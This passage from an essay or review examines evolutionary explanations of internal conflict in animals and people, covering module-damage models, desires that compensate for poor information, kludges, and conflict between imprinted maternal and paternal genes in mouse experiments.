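A second argument is that conflict can help a population cope with a changing environment. Suppose the environment switches between two states with different best actions, and the divided design is too imprecise to detect the switch. A module that has mutated away from the best action for the first state may be closer to the best action for the second. If everyone had the same module, correct for the first state, the whole population would act wrongly in the second. Bisin and Iantchev conclude that disagreement between modules spreads different behaviour across the population, much as an investor spreads money across different shares.

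In the paper's example, the state switches every generation, and animals take the best action for the first state, the best action for the second, or a compromise. The paper reports internal conflict in 78% of the population, but this figure has the same problem as the 63%. The right eigenvector gives about 72% with at least one mutated module. In one kind of animal, the three modules between them favour the best action for each state, but the animal takes the compromise in both states.

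However, the example doesn't show that this variety helps. An animal that takes the best action for one state leaves 1.03 offspring in that state and $1.03\times0.98^2$ in the other. An animal that compromises leaves $1.03\times0.98$ in both. Over two generations, one in each state, every action multiplies a lineage by about 1.019. Different behaviours persist because selection favours none of them, so the conflict is harmless rather than useful.

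Spreading risk can help a family grow if each generation has a fresh mix of habits. Suppose animals with one habit average two offspring each in a wet year and half an offspring in a dry year, while animals with another habit do the reverse. If wet and dry years alternate, a family with only one habit ends each pair of years the same size as it began. If every generation is split evenly between the two habits, the family grows 25% a year. But if offspring copy their parents, 50 animals with each habit become 100 and 25 after a wet year, then 50 and 50 after a dry one, so the family hasn't grown.

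In Bisin and Iantchev's model, children inherit their parents' modules, and the same modules always make the same choice, so only rare mutations renew the variety in choices. That variety could still help a lineage survive a lasting change in conditions, because some animals would already suit the new ones. Conflict would then be useful to the lineage, though an individual with conflicting modules might do worse than its neighbours.

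### Energy, precision and mating

Bisin and Iantchev assume that the unified design is more precise. They argue that more connections allow a network to respond to finer differences but also use more energy, and they cite an estimate that signalling between neurons accounts for over three quarters of the brain's energy use. Their second proposition is that in a changing environment the divided design wins if its precision is above some critical value, and the unified design wins if the divided one is imprecise enough. To tell which design an actual species should have, we would need to measure how precise its brain is and how harmful each mistake is.

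The mating rule matters even more. The main results assume that animals mate only with their own type. An appendix covers random mating, in which each offspring inherits its whole type from one parent. Under random mating, the results still hold near a steady state if the number of offspring in the divided design, multiplied by the share of its males without mutations, exceeds the number in the unified design. If 53% of the males had no mutations, as in the corrected stable example, an undamaged divided animal would need almost 1.9 times as many offspring as an undamaged unified one to meet this condition. Because neither animal is damaged, robustness gives the divided one no advantage, and the whole difference would have to come from saving energy. The condition is sufficient but may not be necessary, so the divided design might still win without meeting it. But the claim that it wins without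 any energy advantage is proved only for animals that mate with their own type.

Simulations offer some support. Bisin and Iantchev cite 1994 work by Angelo Cangelosi, Domenico Parisi and Stefano Nolfi, whose simulated organisms had to eat when hungry and drink when thirsty. The best-adapted organisms evolved one module that activated either a food module or a water module. This shows that selection can produce a divided design, but there is little conflict between the food and water modules when only one is active at a time.

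Biologists could test the damage explanation by comparing individual animals. If internal conflict comes from accumulated damage, animals in the same situation should differ in which parts of their decision-making system conflict, these differences should run in families, and disabling one part should often leave behaviour unchanged. Accumulated damage is a poor explanation for a conflict that nearly every member of a species feels in the same situation, such as the conflict people feel over rich food.

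### Desires that make up for poor information

Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, explain conflicts that a whole species shares. They ask why we want food and sex for their own sake when selection favors only leaving descendants. An animal that knew exactly how each action affected its descendants would do best if it cared only about them. But evolution can give an animal a taste for carrots much more easily than knowledge of vitamin A.

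In their model, an animal accepts or rejects an option, such as a meal. Its chance of success, perhaps of surviving to breed, is $p$ if it accepts and $q$ if it rejects. It gets an imperfect signal about each chance, and it has to interpret both signals by the same rule even if one is more reliable. It values success at 1, and selection can add a direct desire for the meal worth $y$. The best value of $y$ satisfies

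$$\mathbb{E}[\,p-q \mid \text{the animal estimates } p-q \text{ to be } -y\,]=0.$$

A desire should be just strong enough to leave the animal undecided exactly when its two options are equally good on average. The errors the desire causes in other cases don't affect its best strength, because making it slightly stronger changes only choices that were already close.

In one example, the animal perceives $p$ perfectly, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Its chance without the meal is always one third, but its signal about that chance is noise, also spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best desire is then worth one third. It raises the animal's success rate from 50% to about 52.5%, while an animal that knew both chances would succeed about 55.6% of the time.

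One desire may have to serve in different situations. Someone may have good information about whether a hunt is too dangerous but poor information about whether it is safe to leave a steak uneaten, because a famine could come next year even after many good ones. A strong desire for steak would send him on reckless hunts, and a weak one would let him ignore food in front of him. Selection can solve this by making it unpleasant to leave visible food alone. In another of Samuelson and Swinkels' examples, the best design values accepting an option at 1/8 and adds a penalty of 1/4 for turning it down when it is visible, so the total incentive to accept is 3/8 when the option is visible and 1/8 when it isn't.

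This creates internal conflict even for someone who resists. He might like it best if there were no cashews on the table, second best if he ate the ones there, and least if he had to look at them without eating. He may pay to avoid a temptation he knows he would resist. The doers in Shefrin and Thaler's model explain why people restrict their later choices, but the unhappiness of resisting could make hiding the cashews worthwhile even when no later choice is at stake.

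Samuelson and Swinkels deny that such conflict is an evolutionary error. If we removed the opposing desire from the animal in the first example and left its beliefs alone, its success would fall from 52.5% to 50%, so the desire is useful. But correcting the beliefs instead would raise its success above 52.5% and make the desire unnecessary. The conflict helps only because one part of the animal lacks information that is built into another, as with the two guides who trust different evidence. The discomfort of resisting the desire is a further disadvantage, since it can't improve a choice the animal has already made.

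In *Dynamic diversity is the answer to proxy failure*, Kurth-Nelson, Sullivan and colleagues (2024) apply to brains much the same argument that Muraven made for giving artificial agents several goals. They regard each goal, such as feeding or mating, as an imperfect stand-in for evolutionary fitness, so pursuing any one too hard leads an animal away from what selection favours. They describe addiction as getting stuck on a single goal. This is plausible, but their article is a commentary and doesn't test the idea. As with Muraven's agents, a single reward might also prevent the obsession just as well.

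The information account makes the distinctive prediction that we should fear dangers more stubbornly when they give no warning. Samuelson and Swinkels imagine a swamp where each crossing carries a one in 1,000 chance of a fatal snakebite, and a mushroom that kills two times in 1,000 and otherwise makes people sick. The mushroom is more dangerous the first time, but people who get sick learn to stop eating it. People who cross the swamp safely learn nothing, and after 1,000 crossings about 63% of them would have died. Our fear of snakes should therefore persist even when someone assures us that a particular snake is harmless.

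We could test that by comparing fears of equally deadly things that do and don't give warnings. A test based on the quality of information alone would be harder to interpret, because desires need not be strongest where information is worst. Samuelson and Swinkels construct an example in which selection adds no bias where the animal's information is poor, but adds a bias against an option about which it has better information. The bias depends on the errors made in close decisions, and we rarely know what errors our ancestors made in those. Without an independent measure of these errors, someone could explain almost any temptation this way.

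### Patches on an old design

The arguments so far assume that selection finds the best design available within some limit, but it may not always do so. Engineers call a clumsy fix that works a "kludge" (or "kluge"). *Kludged* (Ely, 2011) defines a kludge as a small adaptation that compensates for a basic inefficiency in a design without removing it. In Ely's model, kludges can accumulate so that behaviour stays permanently worse than it could be, even though arbitrarily large innovations keep occurring. In *Kluge* (2008), the psychologist Gary Marcus argued that the human mind is a haphazard construction, in which newer powers of deliberation sit on top of older reflexes.

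Patches to an old brain can block a better design, even if each patch is an improvement when it spreads. Suppose the old brain performs at 60 out of 100, and each patch adds 5. A new design could eventually reach 100, but it starts at 70 because it has no patches of its own. If it appears before any patches, it replaces the old brain. If it appears after three, the old brain is already at 75, and the new design dies out before it can improve.

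On this account, internal conflict is a disadvantage to the organism. A dieter's deliberate plan might oppose an old urge because natural selection added the ability to plan without changing the urge to fit it. Suppressing the ability to plan could make things worse, so that ability may look well designed when considered alone. The flaw appears only when we compare the combination of planning and urge with an arrangement that would have avoided the conflict.

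Bisin and Iantchev say that conflict in their model resembles a kludge but doesn't result from inefficient design. The modules could become more connected, but selection keeps them apart because further connections would do more harm than good. This suggests a way to choose between the explanations. If we could connect two conflicting parts of a brain more closely and the animal did better overall, despite using more energy and facing a greater risk from mutations, that would support the kludge account. If it did worse, the separation would look like good design.

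Comparing species is a more practical test. Kludges depend on what selection had to work with, so related species should share the same kludge even where they now live very differently, and distant species with the same problem should often have a different one. If distant species facing similar uncertainty about food had independently evolved the same temptations, that would favour Samuelson and Swinkels's explanation. Ely's result makes lasting flaws more credible, but it doesn't establish whether any particular human conflict is one.

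### Genes with different interests

All of these accounts, like Livnat and Pippenger's theorem, assume that an animal's parts succeed or fail together. In *Genomic Imprinting*, Haig drops this assumption and studies conflicts among agents within the self that have different measures of evolutionary success.

Most genes in mammals come in two copies, one from each parent, and usually both are active. For a small number of genes, a chemical mark records which parent the copy came from, and only the mother's or only the father's copy is active. Biologists call this genomic imprinting. It leaves the animal without a working backup, so a mutation in the active copy can cause serious disorders. The review *The contribution of imprinted genes to neurodevelopmental and neuropsychiatric disorders* infers that strong selection must have maintained imprinting despite this risk.

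Haig's explanation is that the maternal and paternal copies of a gene can gain from different behaviour. Spurrett's *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* gives the example of Bob, who has a half-sibling, Maddy, through his mother. A gene that Bob inherited from his mother has a one in two chance of being in Maddy too, but a gene from his father isn't in her. If helping Maddy reduced Bob's reproductive success by 10 units, genes from his mother would gain if Maddy's benefit were above 20 units, and genes from his father would never gain. A gene with the same effect whichever parent it came from would have a one in four chance of being in Maddy, so it would gain only if her benefit were above 40.

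The same reasoning applies before birth. A mother's later children may have other fathers, so genes from the father gain more than genes from the mother when a fetus takes extra food from her. Spurrett describes mouse experiments that fit this pattern, in which researchers mixed normal embryo cells with cells whose genes all came from the father or all from the mother. Mice with extra father-derived cells grew larger bodies and smaller brains, and extra mother-derived cells had the opposite effect.

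The biologist Robert Trivers goes far beyond the evidence when he concludes that we literally have "a paternal self and a maternal self". Spurrett argues that conflict between genes doesn't predict that a person will be inconsistent, and probably doesn't produce inner agents that represent each parent's genes. He finds it more plausible that genes could exploit the brain's existing division of labour, so that some of its systems serve the interests of one parent's genes more than the other's.

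Bob may not feel torn, because selection can settle a conflict between the two copies of a gene long before he makes any decision. *Intrafamily and intragenomic conflicts in human warfare* calls this principle "the loudest voice prevails". If a gene increases some behaviour, selection favours more activity in the copy that gains from the behaviour and less in the other, until the other is inactive. If the copy of a helpfulness gene from Bob's mother is the one that stays active, he will simply be helpful. For a gene that *reduces* the behaviour, the opposite copy should stay active. Lasting opposition should therefore arise between two different genes, with the mother's copy of one pushing behaviour one way and the father's copy of the other pushing it back.

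Where this happens, the conflict harms the organism because the genes use resources to counteract each other, though each active gene may benefit. A biologist could distinguish this explanation from the others by checking whether a gene's effect on behaviour depends on which parent it came from. Accumulated damage, poor information and an old patch give no reason to expect that pattern.

### Opposed genes in mice

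In *Impulsive Choice in Mice Lacking Paternal Expression of Grb10 Suggests Intragenomic Conflict*, Dent, Humby and colleagues (2018) looked for opposite effects on impatience from two genes, *Grb10* and *Nesp*. In the brain, only the father's copy of *Grb10* is active. Many of the same cells use the mother's copy of *Nesp* to make a protein called Nesp55. In 2016 the group had found that mice without Nesp55 made more impulsive choices than other mice.

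In the 2018 experiment, 23 male mice chose between a small drop of condensed milk after one second and a drop twice as large after 1, 8 or 16 seconds. All the mice chose the larger drop less often as its delay grew, but those without the father's *Grb10* chose it more often than their normal littermates did. They were no better at stopping a movement they had begun, so the gene seems to affect the choice to wait rather than self-restraint in general. Together, the two experiments suggest that the father's *Grb10* makes mice less patient and the mother's *Nesp* makes them more patient.

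Dent and colleagues call this the first direct evidence that conflict within the genome affects adult behaviour. Losing either gene product doesn't change growth in the womb or before weaning, so the result probably isn't a leftover from competition over the mother's resources. But the difference between the two groups didn't grow reliably with the delay, and it was present even when both drops arrived after one second. It disappeared in sessions where the delays were always equal. Dent and colleagues acknowledge that the mice may have differed partly in how much they disliked the place they associated with waiting.

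Even clear opposition between the genes wouldn't prove that they had different evolutionary interests. If two genes affect patience and each is equally likely to increase or reduce it, they will have opposite effects half the time. A brain with a single purpose can also use opposing signals, as when an animal weighs food against danger. The evidence would be much stronger if the theory had predicted from the family life of mice that the father's genes would increase impatience, and if the effect were weaker in species where family members are equally related through both parents.

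Biologists also disagree about why imprinting evolved. A rival theory, coadaptation, holds that it helps mothers and offspring suit each other. *Genomic Imprinting of Grb10* discusses both theories in relation to Grb10 and explains that many imprinted genes affect early growth in the way the conflict theory predicts. Other researchers claimed that a gene affecting mouse mothers and their pups supported coadaptation, but *Mother and Offspring in Conflict* (Úbeda and Gardner, 2015) argues that the claim was unfounded.

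More recent work on family behaviour is also mixed. In *Deficiency of the paternally-expressed imprinted Peg3 gene in mice has sexually dimorphic consequences for communication and social behaviour* (2024), Tyson, Harrison and colleagues cite their earlier finding that pups lacking *Peg3* called less when separated from their mothers. Only the copy of this gene inherited from the father is active, so the finding fits the idea that a father's genes make offspring more demanding. But losing the gene affects males and females differently, which a simple conflict between the mother's and father's genes doesn't explain.

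In *Investigating the Contribution of the Imprinted Gene Asb4 to Parental Care*, Jones, Higgs and colleagues (2026) describe a test that is now under way. They published their plan in September 2026, before they had any results. They will remove the active copy of *Asb4*, which is inherited from the mother, from the neurons of mice and measure how well the animals build nests and retrieve scattered pups. They predict worse care. Most earlier studies of imprinting and parental care examined genes that are active only in the copy inherited from the father. If losing genes from either parent makes care worse, both sets of genes must normally support it, and a simple conflict between them would explain that behaviour poorly.
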